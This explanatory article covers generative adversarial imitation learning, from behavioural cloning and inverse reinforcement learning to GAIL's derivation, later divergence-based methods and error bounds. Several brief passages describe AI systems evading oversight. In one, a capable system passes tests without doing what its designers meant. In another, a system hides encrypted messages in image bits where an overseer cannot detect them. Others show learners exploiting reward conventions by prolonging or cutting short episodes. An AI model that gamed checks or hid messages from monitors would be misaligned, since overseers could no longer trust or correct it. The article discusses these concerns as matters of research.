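# Generative adversarial imitation learning and its statistical guarantees for copying human behaviour

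## Copying behaviour from demonstrations, and what a guarantee would say

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a machine learning method for copying behaviour. It trains one model to act in an environment and a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the first model's behaviour from recordings of the person or program being copied. The closer the discriminator comes to guessing, the better the training has worked. The method dates from 2016 and is part of imitation learning, a field in which programs learn tasks from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Much of the interest comes from robotics, where people can demonstrate tasks that they don't know how to program (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*).

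Also in 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked which human imitation tasks a machine can perform with some sort of guarantee, and what statistical guarantees are possible. One of the methods they had in mind was adversarial.

### A driver and a copy

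A driver might make 1,000 decisions on each trip, each a small adjustment of the wheel or pedals. The state is the situation at each decision (the car's position and speed, the bend ahead, the traffic), and the action is the adjustment the driver makes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one episode. Here an episode is one trip, so H = 1,000. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions recorded on one trip, and N is the number of demonstrations.

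The driver is called the expert here, but an expert need not be skilled or human. A perfect copy of a driver who tailgates will also tailgate. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) allows for experts of any kind, including algorithms. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds its theory for an arbitrary expert policy, which need not be the best one available.

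To measure how good a copy is, theorists assume that each decision earns a reward, for example a number between 0 and 1, so that a trip of 1,000 decisions scores at most 1,000. The learner never sees this reward. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a trip under policy π, the imitation gap is J(expert) − J(learner).

The learner is judged by a score it is never shown because people often care about an outcome without being able to write down how much. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither felt able to say how much weight each consideration should get.

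### Cloning, and what a small error leads to

The simplest way to copy the driver is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the driver's action from each recorded state, with no practice on the road. ALVINN, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van in essentially this way. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) describes a network with five hidden units that learned in about five minutes from low-resolution camera images paired with the steering of a person driving at about 4 miles per hour.

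Pomerleau also identified a problem with training only on recordings of human driving. A person drives down the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back to the middle. The network will sometimes drift, and it has not been shown how to steer from there. To fix this, Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each camera image, making 14 more that showed the road as if the van were elsewhere on it, and corrected the steering label to match. This works when the camera's position is known and a simple steering model gives the right correction, but few tasks meet such conditions.

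Suppose a clone of the 1,000-decision driver picks a wrong action once in every 1,000 decisions, as long as it stays in states like the recorded ones. If errors were independent and had no consequences, the clone would make one per trip on average, and more than a third of its trips would have none. But a nudge to the right at decision 40 puts the car near the verge at decision 41, with 960 decisions still to come. The driver never went near the verge, so the clone's error rate there could be anything. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that such errors can compound, and gave a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon.

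Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to fix this. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. This repeats for as many rounds as needed. The data then include states the learner reaches through its own mistakes, but an expert must be available throughout training.

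### Inferring a reward

Cloning copies how the driver acts, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain why by inferring a reward function that would account for the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a higher score) can then produce a policy for that reward. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) point out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the driver's.

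Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem with a method that doesn't need to recover the right reward. They describe each state by k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that record things like a collision or being in the middle lane. They assume that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. The imitation gap is therefore the weighted sum of the differences between the driver's feature totals and the learner's, and it can be no larger than the length of the vector of those differences. If the learner's totals lie within ε of the driver's, the gap is at most ε under every permitted weighting, including the unknown true one.

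Their algorithm alternates between two opposing steps. The first finds the weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The second trains a new policy to do well under those weights. The algorithm stops when the widest margin is at most ε, and a suitable mixture of the policies it has found then has the property just described. GAIL also alternates between two opposing steps, but uses a neural network in place of the weights.

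### The parts of a guarantee

Abbeel and Ng then worked out how many demonstrations their method needs. They proved that, with N demonstrations, the imitation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This form of guarantee recurs throughout the later theory.

The tolerance ε is measured in units of reward. On a trip worth up to 1,000 points, ε = 50 means that the copy scores at most 50 points less than the driver on average. The average doesn't show how the losses are spread across trips. If the driver always scores 1,000, an average gap of one point could mean that the copy loses one point on every trip, or that it scores zero on one trip in 1,000 and matches the driver on the rest.

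The N demonstrations are a random sample of the driver's behaviour, and by bad luck they might all come from light traffic. The parameter δ is an upper limit on the chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound fails, not the chance that a given trip goes badly. If δ = 0.05 and a hundred firms each recorded their own N trips and trained a policy on them, one would expect at least 95 of the policies to be within the tolerance.

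How large N must be depends on the method and the problem. Abbeel and Ng work with a discount factor γ, which gives later decisions less weight and makes the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), so that γ = 0.999 corresponds to the 1,000-decision trip. For their method it is enough that

N ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With ten features, ε = 50 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 48,000 trips. Increasing the confidence by making δ a hundred times smaller raises the figure only to about 85,000, whereas increasing the accuracy by making ε ten times smaller raises it to 4.8 million. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and a real learner may well need far fewer trips.

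The short form of the guarantee omits the reward class, the set of rewards over which the guarantee holds, which matters a good deal for adversarial methods. The guarantee has to specify this class because a gap exists only relative to a reward. For Abbeel and Ng, the class consists of the weighted sums of their k features. If the driver also cares about smooth braking and no feature registers braking, the true reward lies outside the class. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is then at most proportional to the largest error that the best weighted sum makes in fitting the true reward, but their theorem does not guarantee that this error is small.

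The standard calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent samples of the same behaviour. A hundred trips contain 100,000 recorded decisions, but successive decisions on a trip resemble each other. Foster and colleagues note that, because of this dependence, the error of a cloned policy does not in general shrink as trips get longer. It is therefore safer to count trips than decisions. Even then, a hundred recordings of one commute on consecutive mornings may provide less information than a hundred independent trips.

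A second assumption is that the learner will act in the same environment the recordings came from, with the same starting conditions and the same response to each action. Pomerleau describes a network that learned to drive well along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side. When it drove the other way along the same road, it swerved from side to side, because it had come to rely on the ditch more than on the road, and the ditch was now on the left. A bound computed from the original direction of travel would not have covered the return trip. This is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations the data came from and those the learner meets.

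Many theorems also assume realizability, which means that the model class contains the truth. In Foster and colleagues' version, the set of policies available to the learner must include the expert's policy. This assumption is stronger than it sounds when the expert is human. If the driver reacts to something in the mirror and the learner has only a forward camera, no setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the driver, however many trips it trains on. Foster and colleagues extend their main results to the case where the assumption fails, but they leave a thorough study of that case to others.

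### The question of 2016

Taylor and colleagues turned to imitation because they thought it was impossible, or nearly so, to specify by hand a goal that a very capable AI system could safely pursue, and they saw no clear way to become confident that a system that learns its goals has learned the right ones. Doing what a trusted human would do, given time to think, seemed a more promising target. They argued that if a system optimized it correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if that human had the system's capabilities. They were doubtful about inverse reinforcement learning because it assumes that people act to maximize some reward, and people are often irrational or badly informed.

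They wanted a guarantee, rather than just training the system and testing it, partly because they had safety-critical systems in mind, where one small mistake can be catastrophic. The standard they discuss is as strict as zero significant mistakes after some initial period. They also expected testing to become less informative as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at finding ways to pass a test without doing what its designers meant.

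In their formal version, a system A receives a question x in ordinary language and must return an answer y of the sort that one particular human would give. A has a large set of that person's past questions and answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The problem is how to train A with a statistical guarantee that it eventually gives good answers, and does so robustly. Paul Christiano, whom Taylor and colleagues credit as a strong influence on this part of their agenda, had already discussed the idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* in September 2015. His proposal builds on adversarial training and has the human carry out the task in a way designed to be easy to imitate. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* poses the question-and-answer problem in almost the same terms.

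Answering a question, like driving, involves a series of decisions. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and each choice depends on the text so far, so Foster and colleagues treat text generation as a case of imitation learning. A 1,000-word answer is roughly like a trip with 1,000 decisions, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything the human wrote.

One solution that Taylor and colleagues considered uses the generative adversarial network, a design from 2014. It has a generator, which produces samples such as images, and a discriminator, which receives generated and real samples and estimates which are real. The two are trained in alternation, the discriminator to classify better and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. Nobody has to specify what makes an image realistic, because the discriminator learns this from examples. In the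 ideal case, where the models are flexible enough and training reaches its end point, the generated samples follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

For question answering, a second system B plays the discriminator. It reads answers and tries to tell A's from the human's, and A trains to fool it. Taylor and colleagues described a way this could fail. If B can judge grammar but not content, a well-formed wrong answer passes as easily as the human's right one, and nothing in the training moves A from the wrong answer to the right one. In terms of the guarantees, B's abilities determine the reward class. If this B cannot tell A's answers from the human's, the gap between A and the human is small under rewards that depend only on grammar, but it could be any size under a reward for correctness.

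A more capable B would help but may not be enough. Elsewhere in the same agenda, Taylor and colleagues discuss an overseer who must judge another system's output, and note that some faults, such as plagiarism, are easier to commit than to detect. In one example, a system hides encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of pictures of cats. A checker without the private key has no effective way to tell these pictures from ordinary ones, even if it is more intelligent than the system that hid the messages.

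## How generative adversarial imitation learning works

Taylor and colleagues considered adversarial training for a system that answers questions. In the same year, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied it to tasks such as walking, where each action affects later situations. Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward and then trains a policy for it. Many such algorithms are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning each time the inferred reward changes, and often the reward itself isn't needed. Ho and Ermon therefore worked out which policy the two stages would produce and looked for a way to train it directly. Their formulas use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so a good policy has a low total cost.

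### Counting what a policy does

The derivation rests on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy does each thing in each state:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the expected number of times that π reaches state s and takes action a there, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. These weighted counts sum to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), over all states and actions. Many later papers divide by this total, which turns the counts into probabilities.

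The expected total cost of a policy is then the sum of ρ_π(s,a) × c(s,a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under every cost function of state and action. A learner with the driver's occupancy measure thus has an imitation gap of zero, whatever the driver's real preferences are.

A table of counts is possible only if the visits to each state equal the trips that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any table of non-negative counts that satisfies this rule belongs to exactly one policy, in which π(a|s) is the count for (s,a) divided by the total count for s. If the counts at a fork in the road are 8 for left and 2 for right, the policy goes left there 80% of the time. If a policy never reaches a state, the counts there are all zero and its choices there make no difference. Matching the expert's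 counts therefore amounts to matching the expert's policy.

The counts also reflect drift, which behavioural cloning does not account for. A clone that ends up on the verge may match the driver's decisions almost perfectly in the recorded states, but its occupancy measure will include many decisions made on the verge, where the driver made none.

### Two stages become one

The form of inverse reinforcement learning that Ho and Ermon start from includes a term for causal entropy,

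H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)],

which is the discounted total of how unpredictable the policy's choices are. (H(π), with a policy in brackets, has nothing to do with the horizon H.) Many policies can be equally good under an inferred cost, and the entropy term selects the most random of them.

The first stage looks for the cost function c that maximizes

−ψ(c) + min over π of [−H(π) + E_π[c]] − E_E[c],

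where E_π[c] is the learner's expected total cost and E_E[c] is the expert's. A cost function does well here if the expert's behaviour is cheap under it and every other policy is expensive. The term ψ(c), the cost regularizer, is a penalty on the cost function itself. Ho and Ermon allow any function of state and action as a candidate, and without a penalty such a large set would easily overfit a small number of demonstrations. The second stage takes the winning c and finds the policy that minimizes −H(π) + E_π[c].

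Their main result is that the two stages together produce the policy that solves a single problem:

min over π of −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

Here ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. To compute ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E), one takes each possible cost function c, subtracts the expert's expected cost and the penalty ψ(c) from the learner's expected cost, and keeps the largest result. It therefore measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are under the cost function least favourable to the learner, after accounting for the penalty.

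The proof combines both stages in one function of the occupancy measure ρ and the cost c. The function is convex (bowl-shaped) in ρ for a fixed c, and concave (dome-shaped) in c for a fixed ρ. Under these conditions, minimizing over ρ and maximizing over c gives the same answer in either order, and that answer is a saddle point. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost at the saddle point, and reinforcement learning finds the policy there. The entropy term makes this policy unique. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, although the experiments use continuous ones.

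### What the regularizer decides

The result holds for any convex ψ (with minor technical conditions), and different choices give different imitation methods.

If ψ is a constant, it penalizes all cost functions equally. If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the expert does, a cost function can then assign that pair an arbitrarily large cost, so ψ* is infinite unless the two occupancy measures agree exactly. The solution copies the expert perfectly, but only if the expert's occupancy measure is known. In a finite set of recordings from a large environment, most state-action pairs have a count of zero simply because nobody happened to record them, for example at a particular speed on a particular bend. Exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting those pairs.

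A different choice sets ψ to zero for cost functions in a chosen set C and to infinity for all others. The learner then minimizes its largest excess cost over C, as in the older apprenticeship methods. In Abbeel and Ng's method, C contains weighted sums of features in which the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, so ψ* is the length of the vector of differences in feature totals. In Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method of 2007, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so ψ* is the learner's largest excess cost on any single feature. These methods can work in large environments, but they can miss whatever the features leave out, such as the driver's smooth braking.

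Their own regularizer, ψ_GA, allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and sets the penalty by the costs it assigns to the expert's state-action pairs:

ψ_GA(c) = E_E[g(c(s,a))], where g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ).

The formula makes more sense if one writes the cost as c = log D, with D between 0 and 1. Then g equals −log D − log(1 − D), which is smallest at D = ½ and grows without limit as D approaches 0 or 1. When one substitutes this into the definition of ψ*, the two terms in log D for the expert's pairs cancel, leaving

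ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))].

This is the usual training objective for a classifier, where D(s,a) is the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Finding the least favourable cost function therefore becomes training this classifier, called the discriminator.

For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). Its score is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures:

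D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m),

where m is the average of the two, and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. (Textbooks usually halve the sum.) The divergence is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal. GAIL therefore minimizes D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy term. In principle it can copy the expert exactly, as the constant regularizer does, but it penalizes small mismatches lightly instead of forbidding them.

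### The algorithm

In practice both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks. Ho and Ermon gave each network two hidden layers of 100 units and started it from random weights. Training then repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions. On most of the simulated robots, each round collected 50,000 state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one gradient step, raising the average of log D on the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's.
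3. Treat log D(s,a) as a cost and take a small step towards a policy with a lower total cost.

In an ordinary generative adversarial network, training can use calculus to adjust the generator's weights, because each weight's effect on the discriminator's output can be traced. That isn't possible here, since the effect of an action passes through the environment, for which the algorithm has no formula. The third step therefore uses reinforcement learning. For each recorded action, it estimates the total discounted cost from that point on and makes actions with lower estimates more likely. If turning the wheel slightly looks like something the driver would do but leads to the verge ten decisions later, the cost of being on the verge raises the estimate for the turn.

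The size of each policy update matters because the cost is noisy and changes every round. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities. They set the entropy weight λ to zero on every task but one, so entropy played little part in the experiments.

Unlike DAgger, GAIL never consults the expert during training, so it has to learn what to do in unfamiliar states by trying actions at random, which takes a lot of practice. On simulated control tasks, it often came close to the expert's scores with only a few demonstrations, but a run of 500 rounds with 50,000 state-action pairs each required 25 million decisions.

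### A worked example

Suppose the task is a single decision at a fork. The expert goes left 80% of the time, and the untrained learner goes left 50% of the time. The best discriminator gives

D(left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38 and D(right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

A right turn is more likely to have come from the learner than from the expert. If each contributed the same number of turns, labelling every left turn "expert" and every right turn "learner" would be correct 65% of the time. The costs are log 0.38 ≈ −0.96 for left and log 0.71 ≈ −0.34 for right. Left has the lower cost, so the policy step makes left turns more likely.

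If the learner moves to 60% left, the new discriminator gives 0.43 for left and 0.67 for right. Left is still cheaper, but by less. At 80%, D is 0.5 for both directions, the costs are equal, and nothing in the training favours a further change. (With a positive λ, the learner would settle slightly below 80%, because the entropy term favours an even split.)

If the learner instead fully optimized against the first discriminator, it would go left every time, because left has a lower cost than right. It would then go left more often than the expert does. The next discriminator's training data would contain right turns only from the expert, so D(right) would be set to 0. The cost of a right turn would fall to minus infinity, and full optimization would send the learner right every time. Small steps avoid this swinging back and forth because the discriminator can change before the learner has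 gone too far.

When the learner matches the expert, it also copies the expert's 20% of right turns. If the road on the right is a dead end, the learner will drive into it on one trip in five. A learner that always went left would drive better, but the next discriminator would penalize it for differing from the expert.

The example assumes that the discriminator has the exact percentages. With only a few recordings, it has estimates, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between samples can be a poor estimate of the divergence between the underlying behaviours.

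### Other measures of distance

Much of the later work still alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy, but minimizes a different distance. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed how to do this for almost any f-divergence. These measures depend on the ratio between two probabilities and include the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the KL divergence in both directions.

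At the fork, the two directions of the divergence give very different values for a learner that always goes left. The reverse divergence, KL(learner ‖ expert), is only log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, because the expert also goes left 80% of the time. The forward divergence, KL(expert ‖ learner), is infinite, because the learner never takes the other branch, which the expert takes 20% of the time. If the learner instead made a U-turn once in a hundred trips and the expert never did, the reverse divergence would be infinite and the forward one could be close to zero. The reverse divergence therefore heavily penalises behaviour the expert never shows, while the forward divergence heavily penalises leaving out any of the expert's habits.

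Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that Fu, Luo and Levine designed to recover a reusable reward, minimizes the reverse divergence between occupancy measures. They built a forward version, FAIRL, by changing only the reward formula. *f-IRL* (2020) disputes the claim about AIRL. AIRL's discriminator has a special form that contains the policy's own action probabilities, and training with it does not minimize the reverse divergence. The claim does hold for a version of AIRL with an ordinary discriminator.

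Like FAIRL, behavioural cloning minimizes a forward KL divergence, but between action probabilities and only in the expert's states. Comparing the two therefore helps to separate the effect of the divergence's direction from the effect of matching states. On a simulated four-legged robot with four demonstrations, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that the advantage over cloning comes mainly from matching the states the expert visits. They ran only three training runs per setting and kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which puts cloning at a disadvantage, but the gap between cloning and the other two methods is far larger than the variation between runs. The experiment didn't show whether the direction of the divergence also matters.

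Restricting the reward also changes the distance. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists several examples. If the reward must stay within a fixed range, the distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of state-action pairs. A penalty on the square of the reward gives the χ² divergence, another f-divergence. If the reward must be smooth, so that similar state-action pairs earn similar rewards, the result is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the expert always drives down the middle of the lane, one learner always drives one metre to the side, and another always drives two metres to the side. Neither learner's state-action pairs overlap with the expert's, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum for both,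 but the Wasserstein distance is half as large for the first learner as for the second.

Some methods in this group need no trained discriminator. In generative moment matching imitation learning, the reward for a state-action pair is its average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's own. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave a range of methods the same tuning budget and found that this one did best overall, though it used more than 10 gigabytes of memory. They recommend considering non-adversarial methods first.

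### Reward bias and off-policy training

GAIL's theory assumes that tasks go on forever, but real episodes end, for example when a robot falls over or a car reaches its destination. Software usually gives zero reward after an episode ends. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that this convention can make the learner prefer behaviour unlike the expert's.

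Their example has three states, analogous to the bottom of a street, the top of the street and a car park. The expert drives up the street and turns into the car park, which ends the episode. A learner drives up, goes back down, drives up again and then turns in. The best discriminator for these two gives D = ½ for driving up, 1 for going back and ⅓ for turning in. GAIL's reward, −log D, is then 0.69 for driving up, 0 for going back and 1.10 for turning in. With γ = 0.99, the total reward is about 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. Because −log D is never negative and no reward follows the end of the episode, the learner can increase its total reward by delaying the end.

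Programmers also use a second form of the reward, log(1 − D), which is never positive. Each step then lowers the total reward, so the learner can do best by ending the episode early, for instance by falling over. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but at the start of training the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, so most steps receive negative rewards and the learner again has an incentive to end episodes early.

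| Reward | Sign | What it favours when the end counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| −log D (GAIL as published) | never negative | long episodes |
| log(1 − D) (also common in GAIL programs) | never positive | short episodes |
| log(1 − D) − log D (AIRL) | either | short episodes early in training |

This bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so it carried no information about the expert. When a simulated one-legged robot had to keep hopping, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach it not to fall. When a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

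They treat the end of an episode as a state like any other. They add an input that marks whether the episode is over, include the "over" state in both the expert's and the learner's data, and let the discriminator assign it a reward. If the expert finishes quickly, the "over" state is typical of the expert and receives a high reward, so the learner no longer gets more reward by taking the detour.

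Discriminator-Actor-Critic also needed less practice than GAIL, about a tenth of the environment steps on average. GAIL discards each batch of experience after one round. The newer algorithm keeps all of it in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on samples from there, which is known as off-policy training. This loosens the connection to the theory, because the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies. Reweighting the samples could correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate, and found that the algorithm worked well without them.

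### Learning without the expert's actions

A video of someone driving shows where the car went but not how hard the driver pressed each pedal. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) adapts GAIL to such recordings by giving the discriminator pairs of successive states (s, s′) instead of state-action pairs. The rest of the algorithm is almost unchanged.

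The one-to-one match with policies no longer holds. If two actions have the same effect, such as braking with the left foot or the right, policies that use them differently produce the same transitions. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want to copy the effect on the environment. Matching single states would lose more information. For example, a car going round a roundabout visits the same positions in either direction, so only the transitions show which way it is going.

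Leaving out the actions also allows the expert and the learner to have different bodies. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow robot that has to imitate a fast one. The slow robot cannot reproduce the fast robot's transitions, so methods for this case instead match how often each state occurs.

### Replacing the two networks with one

Adversarial training can be unstable because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. Garg and colleagues avoid much of this with IQ-Learn, which stores both the reward and the policy in one function. This function, the soft Q-function Q(s,a), gives the expected future reward, plus a bonus for entropy, after taking action a in state s. Reinforcement learning theory already provides a formula for the best policy given Q:

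π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

At the fork, Q(left) only has to exceed Q(right) by log 4 ≈ 1.39 for the policy to go left 80% of the time. One can also recover the reward from Q by subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

Because each Q determines both a reward and a policy, Garg and colleagues could rewrite the original problem, which had two unknowns, as a maximization over Q alone. When Q is a table of numbers, the new objective is concave in Q, so it has a single peak, and the policy at that peak is the solution to the original problem. The objective is not concave in the weights of a neural network. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the sum over actions becomes too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate the policy. The recovered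 reward depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it is hard to reuse in other environments.

IQ-Learn limits the reward by penalizing its square. In theory the penalty applies only to the expert's data, but this was unstable with continuous actions, so the working version applied it to the learner's data too. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) showed in *LS-IQ* that with this change the method minimizes a χ² divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. This divergence has an upper limit, unlike the χ² divergence directly between expert and learner. The best reward also has an upper limit, and is proportional to 1 − 2D, where D is the best discriminator from GAIL. At the fork, with the constant of proportionality set to 1, the reward is 0.23 for left and −0.43 for right.

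Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn has the same reward bias, because it sets the value of finished episodes to zero. In a small test, a point had to reach a target without entering a zone that ended the episode, and IQ-Learn didn't reach the target consistently. Their method, LS-IQ, solved the task by computing the value of finished episodes from fixed rewards for the expert and the learner. LS-IQ also pulls the Q-values of the expert's actions towards a fixed maximum, which improved its scores considerably. The researchers justify this step only by intuition, and acknowledge that the resulting problem is no longer strictly equivalent to the original. *RIZE* (2025) develops the same approach with a reward penalty that adapts during training.

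## From a discriminator that cannot tell to a bound on performance

GAIL and related methods reduce some distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. A small distance is useful only if it implies a small imitation gap, so the earliest theory of GAIL was an attempt to bound the gap by the distance.

### From distance to reward

Suppose one divides each occupancy measure by its total, so that ρ(s,a) becomes the share of a policy's decisions that consist of taking action a in state s (with later decisions counting for less). A policy's expected total reward is then the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), times the average of r(s,a) under these shares. The learner and the expert face the same reward function, so the gap depends only on how the expert's shares ρ_E differ from the learner's shares ρ_L:

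J(expert) − J(learner) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_L(s,a)] × r(s,a).

If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the worst possible reward function pays R_max wherever the expert's share is larger and −R_max wherever the learner's is. The sum then equals R_max times the total of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance D_TV. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, derive the resulting inequality:

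J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ) × D_TV(ρ_E, ρ_L).

For example, a copy of the 1,000-decision driver might make 2% of its decisions on the verge, where the driver never goes, and otherwise behave exactly like the driver. The total variation distance is then 0.02, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 40 points, whatever the driver values. But the algorithms don't usually minimize total variation, so the next step is to bound it by a quantity that training does reduce.

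### Quadratic and linear growth

Behavioural cloning reduces errors only in the states the expert visits. If a clone errs with probability ε at each decision, the chance that it errs at least once on a trip of H decisions is at most εH. In the worst case, a single error loses H points, so the expected loss can be of order εH², which is where Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound comes from.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, extend this to discounted rewards. Their ε is the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the clone's, averaged over the expert's states. A difference in actions leads to different states, and the effects last into later decisions, so the occupancy measures can differ by up to 1/(1−γ) times the average difference in actions. The basic inequality then contributes a second factor of 1/(1−γ). Pinsker's inequality,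 which bounds total variation by the square root of the KL divergence, completes the proof:

imitation gap ≤ 2√2 × R_max × √ε / (1−γ)².

Xu and colleagues describe this bound as tight up to a constant, and give a small example. The expert's only choice that matters is at the start, between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and a state that gives −1. The expert picks the good state 90% of the time and the clone picks it 85% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the clone loses about 10 points. The bound is nearly 300 points, which exceeds the difference of roughly 200 between the best possible policy and the worst. The gap in this example is proportional to ε/(1−γ)², whereas the bound is proportional to √ε/(1−γ)². The example therefore confirms that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, but not that it can grow with the square root of ε.

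For adversarial methods, ε is instead the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures (in the textbook version, which halves the sum). Xu and colleagues show that

imitation gap ≤ 2√2 × R_max × √ε / (1−γ).

The bound has only one factor of 1/(1−γ) because the occupancy measure already includes the states that the learner drifts into. Bounds based on the KL divergence in either direction, or on the χ² divergence, also grow linearly in 1/(1−γ), with different constants.

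With γ = 0.99, ε = 10⁻⁶ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 28 points for cloning and about 0.28 for adversarial matching, on a task where a perfect score is 100. Part of the difference comes from a loose form of Pinsker's inequality in the cloning proof. With the sharper form that Xu and colleagues use in the adversarial proof, cloning's bound falls to 14, still 50 times the adversarial bound.

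But this comparison is misleading, because the two values of ε measure different things. When ε = 10⁻⁶ limits the gap between the clone's action probabilities and the expert's, their occupancy measures can still differ by 0.07 in total variation, compared with only 0.0014 when ε limits the gap between the occupancy measures directly. The adversarial learner has a smaller bound because the calculation assumes that it is a much closer copy.

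Cloning and adversarial matching also need different amounts of data to reach a given ε. For a deterministic expert whose policy is among those the learner can choose, Xu and colleagues prove that cloning's error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of recorded state-action pairs. Their bound for adversarial matching contains a term that shrinks only as 1/√m. They say their results don't show that GAIL is better overall. In their experiments on three simulated robots, with three demonstrations each, cloning did worse than GAIL as γ increased, but it was competitive when given many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues later tightened the analysis of cloning by measuring its error over whole trips instead of single decisions.

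### What a finite sample can show

The adversarial bound assumes that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true occupancy measures is small, but training has access only to samples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that samples can give a completely wrong value for this divergence. For example, the divergence between a Gaussian distribution and any finite set of samples from it is log 2, the largest value possible.

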